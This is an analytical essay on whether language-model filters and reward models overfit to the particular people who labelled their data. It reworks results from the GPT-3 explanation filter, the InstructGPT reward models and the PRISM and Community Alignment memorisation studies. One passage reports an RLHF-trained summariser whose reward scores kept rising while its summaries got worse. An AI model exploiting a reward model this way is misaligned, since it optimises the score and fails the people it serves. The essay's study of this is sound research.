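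A smaller experiment in *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) found no gap. The researchers had 73 people write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. They trained models on questions from a random selection of writers and tested them on questions from the rest, then compared this with random splits that had equally large training sets. They say they replicated Geva and colleagues' finding, but average accuracy over their seven comparisons was 87.5% for both types of split.

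There are two likely reasons. First, Malaviya and colleagues asked workers to write no more than 32 questions each, less than 3% of the dataset, so nobody could dominate it as the top writers dominated OpenBookQA. Second, their models reached 87% after training on only 332 to 415 of these questions, so the models must have learned most of what they needed beforehand and had little to gain from learning any writer's habits.

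Malaviya and colleagues then trained only on the third of authors who took the most shortcuts, such as working quickly or copying phrases from the passage. Average accuracy on the remaining authors' questions fell to 85.1%, and it was lower than with randomly chosen authors in six of the seven comparisons. A developer who happens to recruit careless authors may therefore get a model that generalises worse. However, part of the fall may again be due to the difficulty of the test questions, since they came from the more careful authors and models that rely on shortcuts did worse on such questions.

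In these studies, the clearest signs of author-specific learning come from datasets or samples where a few people each supplied a large share of the examples. The studies also differ in task, dataset size and model, so this pattern is only suggestive. A better test would cap the number of questions per author within one dataset, keep its total size fixed and see whether the gap between seen and unseen authors shrinks.

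Other researchers have adopted the split without measuring its effect. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* introduced a dataset of yes-or-no questions in 2021, with 23 people writing the training questions and six others writing the test questions, but it reports no random split for comparison.

### From authors to raters

In all these experiments, the annotators wrote the text on which the models were tested, so a model could recognise an annotator's style and apply that person's habits. A filter trained on randomly assigned machine-written texts can't identify raters this way, so we can't infer from the drops on OpenBookQA how much accuracy it would lose with new raters.

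The control for difficulty also stops working. Suppose that a filter has 4,000 training labels from raters who accept 80% of explanations that repeat the question, and that a new, strict rater accepts 10%. If the developer replaces 100 of the labels, or 2.5%, with labels from the strict rater, the filter's predicted acceptance rate for repetitive explanations falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, and its agreement with the strict rater hardly improves. Agreement stays low because the filter has no information about which texts the strict rater will judge, but Geva and colleagues' reasoning would take it to mean that the texts were hard to judge. If the strict rater had also written the explanations, in a recognisable style, the same 100 examples might have been enough for the model to learn the stricter rule and apply it to that rater's texts.

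Geva and colleagues limited their advice to tasks in which annotators write free text. Wiegreffe and colleagues followed it for their explanation filter, even though that filter was trained on raters' judgements.

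## The GPT-3 explanation filter and its second test set from new raters

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested their explanation filter on new raters by having a second group judge the same explanations as the first, so any difference between the two sets of labels must come from the judging. They conclude that their model "doesn't overfit to specific annotators". Their results support a weaker claim, because the filter generalised well on most measures but lost half its advantage on one.

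### The critic for commonsense statements

The idea for the filter came from the critic that West and colleagues trained on 8,000 judgements of commonsense statements. They don't say how many people made the judgements. They used only workers who had judged similar statements accurately before, and counted a statement as accepted if the worker said it was at least sometimes true.

The judgements were split at random, so the critic's test score doesn't measure how well the critic would do with new raters. The higher acceptance rates after filtering are slightly better evidence, since they come from a separate round of judging with three raters per statement. But workers needed the same qualification for both rounds, so some may have taken part in both.

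Acceptance can also change between rounds even without a filter. Raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's statements in one round and 73.3% in another. West and colleagues attribute this partly to variation in the raters and partly to the use of different events in the second round. A five-point gap between familiar and new raters could therefore arise without any fault in the filter, and a good test needs to allow for this.

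They also trained partial-input versions of the critic. Random scores had an average precision of 79.3%, and the full critic reached 94.0%. A version given only the inference (such as "gets in shape") reached 81.9%, and one given only the event ("starts running") reached 86.2%. A version that used both parts but couldn't relate them to each other reached 87.1%. So about half of the critic's improvement over random scores came from recognising odd phrases, such as a person having a fire in the bath, and the other half came from recognising events and inferences that don't fit together.

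In an appendix, West and colleagues also trained a useful critic on a much smaller sample, 1,400 judgements of GPT-3's statements. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of the test statements raised acceptance from 79.3% to 90.7%. This figure is rough because the test set had only 300 statements with one judgement each, and the split was again random.

### Five explanations for each question

Wiegreffe and colleagues adapted the method to explanations of answers in CommonsenseQA and SNLI. They gave GPT-3 a question and its correct answer, along with 8 to 24 other questions whose answers they had explained themselves. GPT-3 then wrote five explanations, one by always taking the most likely next word and four by random sampling.

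The sampled explanations were usually worse than those made from the most likely words. For SNLI, all three raters accepted only 11.3% of the sampled explanations, compared with 31.5% of the others. However, 51.2% of the questions had at least one explanation that all three accepted, so a filter that could find it would be useful.

Raters saw the question, the correct answer and all five explanations together, and ticked the explanations that adequately explained the answer. They had to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed, and to accept an explanation if at least part of it was acceptable and sufficient, even if the rest rambled. In the first round, raters took a median of 35 to 39 seconds to judge all five explanations.

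Three people judged each explanation, so for each task the filter had about 13,500 judgements of 4,500 explanations to learn from. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T0-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to predict whether at least two of the three raters had accepted an explanation. In the main tests, they counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three had accepted it. They chose this combination because it did best in preliminary experiments. They trained every model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

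One of the paper's examples shows how fine the distinctions can be. The premise describes an officer standing beside a large structure, and the hypothesis, that an officer enjoys coffee in a shop, contradicts it. The explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability was that a uniformed officer is "not necessarily" enjoying coffee in a shop, which would explain a neutral label better than a contradiction. The filter instead selected the explanation that standing to one side is not the same as enjoying coffee in a shop. All three raters accepted the filter's choice but not the other.

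### Old and new raters on the same explanations

Fourteen people labelled the training and validation data for SNLI, and eleven labelled the test set, which had 1,250 explanations for 250 questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues then recruited seven people who had not taken part in any of their earlier annotation tasks to judge the same 1,250 explanations. They call the resulting labels Test2.

The table compares the filter with several alternatives. The likelihood baseline picks the explanation to which GPT-3 assigns the highest probability, which for 96.4% of the questions is the one made from the most likely words. The explanation-only model is a partial-input baseline that is not given the question. The single-judgement filter was trained on one randomly chosen judgement of each explanation instead of the majority of three. The oracle ceiling is the best score any selector could get, given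 which candidates the raters accepted.

Best-of-five accuracy is the percentage of questions for which all three raters accepted the chosen explanation. Average precision evaluates the ranking of all 1,250 explanations.

| | Accuracy, old raters | Accuracy, new raters | Average precision, old raters | Average precision, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 38.7 | 35.0 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Single-judgement filter | 38.5 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 52.8 |
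| Explanation-only model | 30.9 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 likelihood | 32.0 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| Random choice | 14.7 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Oracle ceiling | 52.4 | 46.4 | 100 | 100 |

With the new raters, the filter's accuracy was 3.7 points lower and its average precision was 1.9 points higher. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the two sets of results comparable and base their claim about overfitting on this comparison.

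### Why the ceiling fell

Part of the fall in accuracy occurred because the new raters unanimously accepted at least one explanation for only 116 of the 250 questions, compared with 131 for the old raters. These counts limit the accuracy that any filter could reach. The filter achieved 74% of the maximum possible accuracy with the old raters and 75% with the new ones.

The new raters were no stricter overall, saying yes to 29.5% of explanations, compared with 29.3% for the old raters. But they agreed with each other slightly less often (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 instead of 0.50), so they unanimously accepted only 171 explanations, ten fewer than the old raters, and more of these were for the same questions.

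A unanimous verdict from three people is quite unstable. To see how unstable, suppose that raters are interchangeable and that each explanation has its own probability of acceptance. A common assumption is that such probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When alpha is 0.50, as for the old raters, the probability that k raters all accept a randomly chosen explanation is then

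$$P_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{0.293 + i}{1 + i}$$

where 0.293 is the overall acceptance rate. For three raters this gives 14.5%, which matches the actual share of unanimously accepted explanations. For six raters it gives 9.0%. So if one panel of three accepts an explanation unanimously, a second panel does the same with probability 9.0/14.5, or about 62%.

On this model, a new panel would fail to unanimously accept almost 70 of the 181 explanations that the old raters all accepted, and would unanimously accept about as many others instead. This would happen even if no rater had peculiar habits. Wiegreffe and colleagues report how far the raters in each group agreed, but not how often the two groups gave the same verdict on an explanation. The project's public repository, *few shot explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2022), contains the judgements and the trained filters,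 so other researchers may be able to work this out.

### Comparison with a baseline that learned from no rater

The likelihood baseline also improves, from 61% of the ceiling with the old raters to 68% with the new ones. It never learned from any rater's judgements, so it can't have fitted the old raters' habits. This suggests a drawback of dividing by the ceiling, which is that the new labels made a given share of it easier to reach. If so, the filter should have improved too, but it gained less than two points.

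The filter's lead over the baseline is therefore more informative. The lead in accuracy fell from 6.7 points to 3.4, which looks like a substantial loss.

Some of this loss comes from the new labels leaving less room for improvement. With the old raters, the baseline failed where another explanation would have succeeded on 20.4% of the 250 questions. With the new raters, this was 14.8%. The filter's lead was 33% of the possible improvement with the old raters and 23% with the new ones. At 33%, its lead with the new raters would have been 4.9 points. The actual lead was 1.5 points lower, a difference of fewer than four questions.

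The fall in the lead, from 6.7 to 3.4 points, is only about eight of the 250 questions. The filter and the baseline usually make the same choice, and the lead depends almost entirely on the 91 questions where the filter passed over the explanation made from the most likely words. Under the model of interchangeable raters, a second panel would typically shift the lead by roughly four to seven questions in either direction. A fall of eight is on the large side for chance alone, but it's weak evidence of overfitting.

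Wiegreffe and colleagues also scored the filter with a more lenient standard, under which an explanation is acceptable if at least two of the three raters accepted it. The filter's accuracy was 60.3% with the old raters and 59.2% with the new ones, compared with 51.2% and 50.4% for the baseline. Its lead fell from 9.1 to 8.8 points, a change of less than one question. As a share of the available room for improvement, the lead rose slightly, from 30% to 32%.

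The result for majority acceptance deserves more weight than the one for unanimous acceptance. The filter learned to predict majority acceptance, and this standard gives about twice as many acceptable explanations to test on (347 for the old raters and 350 for the new). Majority verdicts are also more stable; in the model, a second panel would repeat 74% of the first panel's majority acceptances. If the filter had learned habits peculiar to the old raters, its lead should have shrunk by this standard too.

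### Whether the old test raters were familiar

Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report how many of the eleven people who labelled the test set had also labelled training data. If none had, both test sets would measure performance on new raters, and comparing them would not show the effect of familiarity. Some probably had, since they describe only the Test2 group as new to their tasks.

The validation set gives a partial answer because the same fourteen raters labelled both it and the training data. It contains 100 SNLI questions with 500 explanations. The next table shows the filter's lead over the likelihood baseline, in percentage points, on all three sets of labels.

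| Labels | Accuracy, 3 of 3 accept | Accuracy, 2 of 3 accept | Average precision, 3 of 3 accept | Average precision, 2 of 3 accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, training raters | 4.8 | 6.8 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| Test, old raters | 6.7 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 17.2 |
| Test2, new raters | 3.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The filter's lead was larger with the new raters than with its own training raters in three of the four columns. The exception is accuracy on unanimously accepted explanations, where the difference was 1.4 points. The comparison is loose because the validation questions are few and differ from the test questions. But Wiegreffe and colleagues used the validation set to choose the learning rate, which should have favoured the filter on that set if it had any effect.

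### Picking one explanation and ranking them all

For unanimously accepted explanations, the filter's lead over the baseline in average precision grew from 14.9 points with the old raters to 21.0 with the new ones, while its lead in accuracy halved. Most of the growth came from the baseline, whose average precision fell by 4.2 points. Since the baseline had learned from no rater, its fall shows how much average precision can change just because different people did the judging. The filter's average precision rose by only 1.9 points, which is less than the baseline's fall and less than the standard errors across the filter's five training runs (3.5 points with the old raters and 4.8 with the new ones). So average precision gives no sign of a loss, but it doesn't show that the filter works better for new raters either.

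The measures can diverge because picking the best of five only requires comparing explanations of the same question, while ranking all 1,250 also requires recognising which questions GPT-3 explained well. GPT-3's likelihood is poorly suited to the full ranking because a text's probability also depends on its length and on how predictable its wording is. A filter could therefore get somewhat worse at choosing between explanations of one question and still rank all 1,250 far better than the baseline.

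Accuracy is the more relevant measure for this filter's intended use, while average precision is more relevant for a filter with a cutoff, such as the commonsense critic.

The evidence makes a large loss with new raters unlikely, but it can't rule out a loss of a few points in best-of-five accuracy, and Wiegreffe and colleagues should have limited their claim accordingly. We would also expect any loss to be small because the text is machine-written and so, unlike the questions that Geva and colleagues studied, doesn't reveal who the annotator was.

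### Training on fewer judgements

The single-judgement filter's accuracy fell by 2.3 points with the new raters, compared with 3.7 for the main filter, even though training without a majority vote should have made it more vulnerable to the habits of individuals. It also scored higher than the main filter on both measures with these raters, despite using a third as many judgements.

The differences between the two filters are small relative to the variation between training runs, so they do not show that single judgements are better. On CommonsenseQA, the majority labels did better, with an accuracy of 59.9% compared with 57.4%. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that three judgements per explanation may not be worth the expense. The comparison provides little evidence about how many raters are needed, because the single judgements were drawn at random from those of the same fourteen raters.

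### What the filter learned to prefer

The explanation-only model got 30.9% of the questions right with the old raters, twice the random score and nearly as high as the score from GPT-3's likelihood. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that it relied on shallow features such as grammar and factuality. With the new raters its accuracy fell by 3.1 points, about as much as the full filter's. When two of three votes were enough, it scored 50.5% with the old raters and 50.6% with the new ones.

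So the new raters seem to have responded to much the same features that the model learned from the explanations alone. These could be real signs of a good explanation or a shared artefact, such as a preference for fluent text.

In another experiment, raters answered more detailed questions about the 91 SNLI explanations that the full filter had chosen over the one made from the most likely words. They judged that the filter's choices gave more new information and supported the answer better, but had worse grammar. Average acceptability rose from −0.5 to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is evidence that the filter does not simply reward fluency.

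Raters were less impressed by GPT-3's explanations for SNLI, preferring them to human-written ones 40.7% of the time without the filter and 43.2% with it. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't count this as an increase. They point out that the filter changed which explanation was chosen for only about a third of the questions, and that many questions had no good explanation to choose. For CommonsenseQA, where the filter changed the choice for 62.4% of questions, the preference for GPT-3 rose by 15 to 24 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't say whether any of these raters had labelled training data, so neither experiment is a clean test on new people.

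### Who the new raters were

Anyone who wanted to judge explanations first had to pass an exam, which Wiegreffe and colleagues marked against their own answers. In the first round, 17 people scored between 5 and 14 out of 18, and the researchers set the pass mark at the median, 11. Raters for SNLI also had to get at least seven out of eight on a second exam about the task. The researchers had also written the example explanations that GPT-3 imitated, so their idea of a good explanation influenced both the text and who judged it.

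They kept screening raters during the work. They removed a rater's judgements and had other people redo them if the rater finished tasks implausibly fast, or if leaving those judgements out substantially improved Krippendorff's alpha. Removing careless raters makes sense, but alpha also falls when a careful rater consistently applies an unusual standard. A rater who rejected nearly every explanation that repeated the question, as in the earlier worked example, might well have been removed.

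This screening probably helped the filter generalise, because it made the old and new groups more alike. It also means that the Test2 results apply to other people who would have passed the same screening, but users of the explanations never take the exam. The raters came from five mainly English-speaking countries, and Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that people in other populations may judge explanations quite differently.

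A few people also did most of the judging. Each of the 750 tasks in the original test set covered one question and its five explanations. The median rater completed 26 tasks, so the six least active raters completed at most 156, and the other five completed at least 79% of the total. By the same reasoning, three of the seven people in the new group did at least 65% of the work. Those three judged an average of at least 163 of the 250 questions each. When acceptance has to be unanimous, each of them could reject any explanation of the questions they judged, even if the other raters accepted it.

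The published error bars measure only how much the results vary when the same model is trained from different random seeds, with the questions and raters held fixed. For the filter's accuracy, they are 0.7 points with the old raters and 1.2 with the new ones. They make the 3.7-point fall look more certain than it is, because another seven raters might have produced a larger fall or none. How much seven raters can establish depends on how much individual raters differ, which the paper doesn't report.

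Wiegreffe and colleagues collected a second set of labels only for SNLI. Raters agreed less on CommonsenseQA, with an alpha of 0.32 on the training and validation data and 0.40 on the test data, compared with about 0.50 for SNLI. This may mean that individual standards differ more, which would give a filter more personal habits to learn. But the CommonsenseQA training and validation labels came from 34 people, compared with 14 for SNLI, so each person had less influence on average.

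*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) applied a larger version of the filter, built on the language model T5-11B, to explanations for datasets outside the tested models' training data. Workers from Prolific, another marketplace for paid tasks, rated explanations by 13 models. The filter's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the workers' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was the highest of the four automatic measures compared, so the filter had evidently learned something that matters to people outside the original pool. But the questions and the models that wrote the explanations had changed along with the raters, and the correlation doesn't show how much each change reduced the filter's agreement with raters.

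## OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models tested on held-out labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Wiegreffe and colleagues had to recruit new raters to test their filter, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models with the raters they already had, leaving a different group out of the training data each time. The models were about three percentage points less accurate on the group left out. In a separate check, newly hired raters judged the finished model.

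### From rankings to scores

OpenAI calls its raters labelers. They first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The labelers then ranked several machine-written answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used the reward model's scores to train the language model further.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual way to turn two scores into a prediction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

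$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.6. The difference is 1.4, which gives a predicted probability of 0.80 that a labeler prefers A. Scores of 102.0 and 100.6 would give the same prediction. Training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. The penalty is 0.22 if the labeler chose A and 1.62 if they chose B, so an unlikely choice changes the scores much more than a likely one.

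The formula has no term for the person judging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, points out that the model therefore assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. When they don't, the fitted scores are a compromise. If 80% of the training judgements favour A over B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is 1.39, whether each labeler sometimes picks B or a fifth of them always do.

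Labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they instead processed all the pairs from each ranking together. The training set had 33,207 prompts, or about 830 rankings per labeler if each prompt was ranked once.

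### How OpenAI chose its labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers chose subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this selection as a sign that the labelers' job was to extend the researchers' judgement.

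The researchers then trained the labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In a voluntary survey with 19 responses, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), and three quarters of respondents were under 35. The shared screening and advice still probably made the labelers' judgements more alike, as screening probably did for Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters.

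### Leaving out each group in turn

Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They used K-fold testing with a six-billion-parameter reward model and three random seeds. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the higher score to the answer the labeler preferred, however small the difference.

The reward models were right 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time for labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time for held-out labelers. An appendix to the paper gives "inter- and intra-group" accuracies of 72.4% and 69.6% "respectively", which would mean that the models did better on held-out labelers. But the main text gives 69.6% for the held-out group and calls it a small decrease, so the appendix almost certainly has its labels reversed. The error bars also fit this reading, since each held-out score depends on a single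 group of people and should vary more than an average over four.

The paper describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals. If that applies to these figures and the two errors are independent, the gap is 2.8 percentage points, plus or minus about 1. That margin is probably too narrow, because there were only five groups of labelers. The reward models probably lose some accuracy with new labelers, but the size of the loss is less certain.

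### How much 2.8 points matters

Guessing would be right half the time, so the 2.8-point drop in accuracy erased about an eighth of the models' advantage over chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, found that doubling the training data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, gaining 2.8 points would take about two and a half doublings. This is only a rough guide because the task was different, but it suggests that the gap is small, though not trivial.

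The labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, so a reward model predicted the choices of labelers it was trained on about as well as another labeler's choices did. It was about three percentage points less accurate for new labelers.

A model could score above 72.6%, because one person's choice is a noisy guide to another's, so the models may still have had something to learn about familiar labelers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a common assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 80% of that population prefers A, two random people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks A agrees with 80% of them.

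Under this assumption, an agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with a maximum accuracy anywhere between 72.6% and 83.6%. The lower figure applies if labelers are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if every pair divides them equally. In the summarisation project, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so combining people's judgements removed some noise there. The InstructGPT reward models may therefore have had room to improve even on familiar labelers. (Labelers could also declare ties, which OpenAI dropped from the training data but may have counted in the agreement rate.)

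A filter trained on a few thousand judgements from a dozen people could easily have a larger gap between its own annotators and new ones. Each person would supply a twelfth of the data on average, compared with a fortieth for InstructGPT, so one unusual annotator would have more influence.

### What an average over groups can hide

With about 40 labelers, the groups averaged eight people each. If a reward model agreed with seven members of a held-out group 72% of the time and with the eighth 53% of the time, barely better than chance, its accuracy on the group would be 69.6%, assuming everyone judged equally many pairs. The accuracy would be the same if the model agreed with each of the eight 69.6% of the time. In the first case, most new labelers would notice no difference, but a few would find the scores nearly useless. Ouyang and colleagues published only the overall average, which fits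 either case.

Leaving out one labeler at a time would show how well the other 39 predict each person. Leaving out a group is a harder test, because it may also remove the only other people who share that person's taste. A study could combine the two designs by training without a whole group but reporting a result for each member. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), which is not about language models, comes close to this. It divides raters into ten groups, trains without one group, and calculates standard errors across individual raters. It also tests separately on items that were not in the training data.

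OpenAI's five groups of labelers also judged largely different answers, because OpenAI saved money by having only one labeler judge most comparisons. Some comparisons are much harder than others. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labelers and on how close the summaries were. One reward model from that project chose the improved version of an edited summary 82.8% of the time, but agreed with labelers about news summaries only 66.5% of the time. A low score on one of the InstructGPT groups could therefore come from harder pairs rather than unusual preferences, as with Geva and colleagues' question writers.

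Rotating the groups partly removes this problem from the average. Each group is held out once and used for training four times, so a group with hard comparisons lowers both accuracies. The difference between them is then fair, as long as the comparisons used to test familiar labelers were as hard as those used when the same people were held out.

Rotating which group is left out doesn't help if the groups worked on different subjects. If one group judged most of the answers about computer code, leaving it out would remove both those labelers and most of the code, and either could lower accuracy. Timing can cause the same problem, because OpenAI revised its instructions during the project and labelers who joined late may have applied different rules. A better test would have people from several groups judge the same answers, as the old and new raters did for Wiegreffe and colleagues.

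Part of the gap could also arise because the reward model learned to identify individual labelers. Labelers wrote 6,623 of the training prompts, about 20%. If some of them also ranked answers to their own prompts, the reward model could have used a prompt's style to predict who would judge it.

### Whether new labelers preferred the finished model

In a separate check, OpenAI hired labelers who had produced no training data. They came through the same vendors as the training labelers but didn't take the screening test. They compared answers from different language models, including InstructGPT and the original GPT-3, and preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT wasn't simply overfitted to its training labelers' preferences.

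This is good evidence that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 for people other than those who had trained it. But comparing the two models is a much easier test than predicting individual choices. One prompt in the paper asks, in French, for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three requests for other stories, while InstructGPT began to tell the story. A new labeler would prefer InstructGPT's answer even if the reward model had learned several odd preferences from the people who trained it. The reward model mostly had to choose between answers from models already trained on demonstrations, where such preferences could decide the result.

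A reward model can also be accurate on new labelers and still produce a language model they dislike. In the summarisation project, OpenAI trained a language model to get higher scores from the reward model. Labelers' opinion of the summaries improved at first but fell with further training, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and the language model was now producing summaries outside that range. Accuracy on an ordinary test set, from any group of labelers, doesn't measure how reliable the scores are on such summaries.

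The newly hired labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, more than the screened ones did. Their comparisons may have been easier, or they may have been a more uniform group. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how accurately a reward model predicted the new labelers' choices. That would have been a stronger test than the rotation, in which every labeler had passed the screening and worked with the researchers.

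Ouyang and colleagues limit their claim about the reward models to "held-out labelers drawn from the same set as the training labelers". They also call the check with new labelers preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

The qualification matters because the labelers may have shared habits. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had a clear answer. The researchers suspect this is partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what is known. If so, the labelers' shared instructions helped cause the hedging, and neither test would reveal that.

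### Later tests

AI laboratories don't seem to have published a comparable test in a research paper in 2025 or 2026. One could still appear in a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.

Other published tests of reward models use new prompts but don't isolate the effect of new annotators. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected new prompts and had three annotators rate each answer on a seven-point scale. The reward models' scores broadly followed the ratings, but Meta's account doesn't separate familiar annotators from new ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark for reward models, emphasises that its human-written prompts are unseen, so it tests generalisation to new requests but not to new people.

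The most similar later results come from public datasets that identify each user. For example, a reward model in *PEBS* (2026) correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by 278 people who were not in its training data. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 69.6%, because the users came from 75 countries and the prompts and answers were different.

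## What reward models memorise about users in PRISM and Community Alignment

In PRISM and Community Alignment, the people who judged the answers also wrote most of the prompts, whereas InstructGPT's labelers wrote about a fifth. A reward model therefore has much more text to recognise them by, as Geva and colleagues' model recognised question writers. Verhoeven and colleagues used both datasets to measure what reward models memorise. They held out whole users, so their results are also evidence of how much a reward model gains from training on a person's other choices.

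### The two datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people on Prolific in late 2023. They asked each person to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt. The user rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then gave two answers at each later turn.

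*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset built with 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four answers at each turn, and the annotator picked the best. Most answers came from a prompt that asked for diverse values, because the researchers had found that ordinary sampling gives answers too similar to show how people's values differ.

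Both datasets record which user made each choice, along with details such as age and education. Few datasets offer this, which is partly why *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, used PRISM.

Verhoeven and colleagues converted the ratings and choices into pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They got 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users in PRISM, or roughly 41 per user. They used only the English conversations of a demographically balanced group in Community Alignment, which left 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States, or roughly 178 per user.

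### Memorisation of a single pair

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on an example makes to a model's performance on that same example. For a preference pair, Verhoeven and colleagues define it as

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair not in training data}\,]$$

where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice, calculated from the two answers' scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each expectation is an average over reward models trained on different parts of the dataset.

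If p averages 0.90 when the pair is in the training data and 0.60 when it isn't, counterfactual memorisation is 0.30. A pair with averages of 0.97 and 0.95 scores only 0.02, but so does a pair with averages of 0.32 and 0.30, which the reward models usually get wrong whether or not they were trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analyse the two averages separately.

Training can produce a high value without changing the ranking. With averages of 0.90 and 0.60, the reward models probably rank most such pairs correctly in both cases, and memorisation mainly makes them more confident. The added confidence would make little difference to a filter that picks the better answer, but it could matter to a developer who trains a language model on the scores.

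All of a user's pairs enter or leave the training data together, so a reward model trained without a pair also lacks everything else from that user. Let a be the average p when the pair is in the training data, b the average when only the user's other pairs are, and c the average when none of them are. Then

$$\text{CM} = a - c = (a - b) + (b - c)$$

The first bracket measures memorisation of the pair. The second measures the benefit of having trained on the user. Averaged over many pairs, the second bracket is the held-out-annotator gap, measured in probabilities instead of accuracy. If b is 0.70 in the example, 0.20 of the 0.30 comes from the pair and 0.10 from the user.

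Verhoeven and colleagues measured a and c but not b, so they can't say how large the gap is for held-out annotators. They could have estimated b without extra training runs by holding out a few conversations from each training user and testing on those.

They acknowledge that their design could confuse differences between pairs with differences between users, but think this unlikely because counterfactual memorisation varies much more among one user's pairs than it does from user to user. That is reasonable evidence that the pairs they call memorised don't just belong to a few unusual people. But it doesn't show that training on a user has little effect. If training on a user raised p by 0.10 for every pair in the dataset, all users would benefit equally, leaving no variation between them to detect.

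### Twenty-five training runs

Ideally, the researchers would have trained a separate reward model without each user's data, which would have taken about 1,400 training runs for PRISM. They had the resources for only 25 runs per dataset. Each user's data was included in 20 of these runs and left out of the other five. An automatic search chose which users to leave out of each run, so that any two users were left out together in at most three runs. More overlap would have made it hard to separate the effects of leaving out each user.

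Verhoeven and colleagues trained each reward model from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. They made three passes through the data, although validation accuracy was best after one. The extra passes lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers chose to overtrain, following earlier research on memorisation, so a developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation.

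Even so, large values were rare. Most pairs had a high p whether or not they were in the training data.

### Which features predict memorisation

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues used automatic tools to measure 84 properties of each answer, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They described each pair by the differences between the preferred and rejected answers on these properties, along with information from the datasets, including the user's background and, for PRISM, which models had written the answers.

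A small neural network learned to predict from these features how well the reward models did on each pair. On PRISM, R-squared, the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.56 for p with the pair in training, 0.52 for p with the pair held out, and 0.39 for the difference between these two values of p, which is counterfactual memorisation. The figures for Community Alignment were 0.63, 0.38 and 0.33.

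So the features leave more than 60% of the variation in memorisation unexplained. Some of that is probably noise, since the held-out average for each pair comes from only five reward models. But the R-squared values may be too high. Verhoeven and colleagues tested the neural network on a random fifth of the pairs, so its training data included the same users and often the same preferred answer. They had avoided this overlap between users when they trained the reward models.

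They then used SHAP, which splits each prediction into contributions from individual features. These contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. For example, if the network predicts 0.25 for a pair and the average is 0.15, a strong preference might contribute +0.12 and the answers' length −0.02.

The table shows the average size of the contributions to predicted memorisation from six groups of features, ignoring sign, and the R-squared that each group achieves alone. Only the relative size of the contributions matters here.

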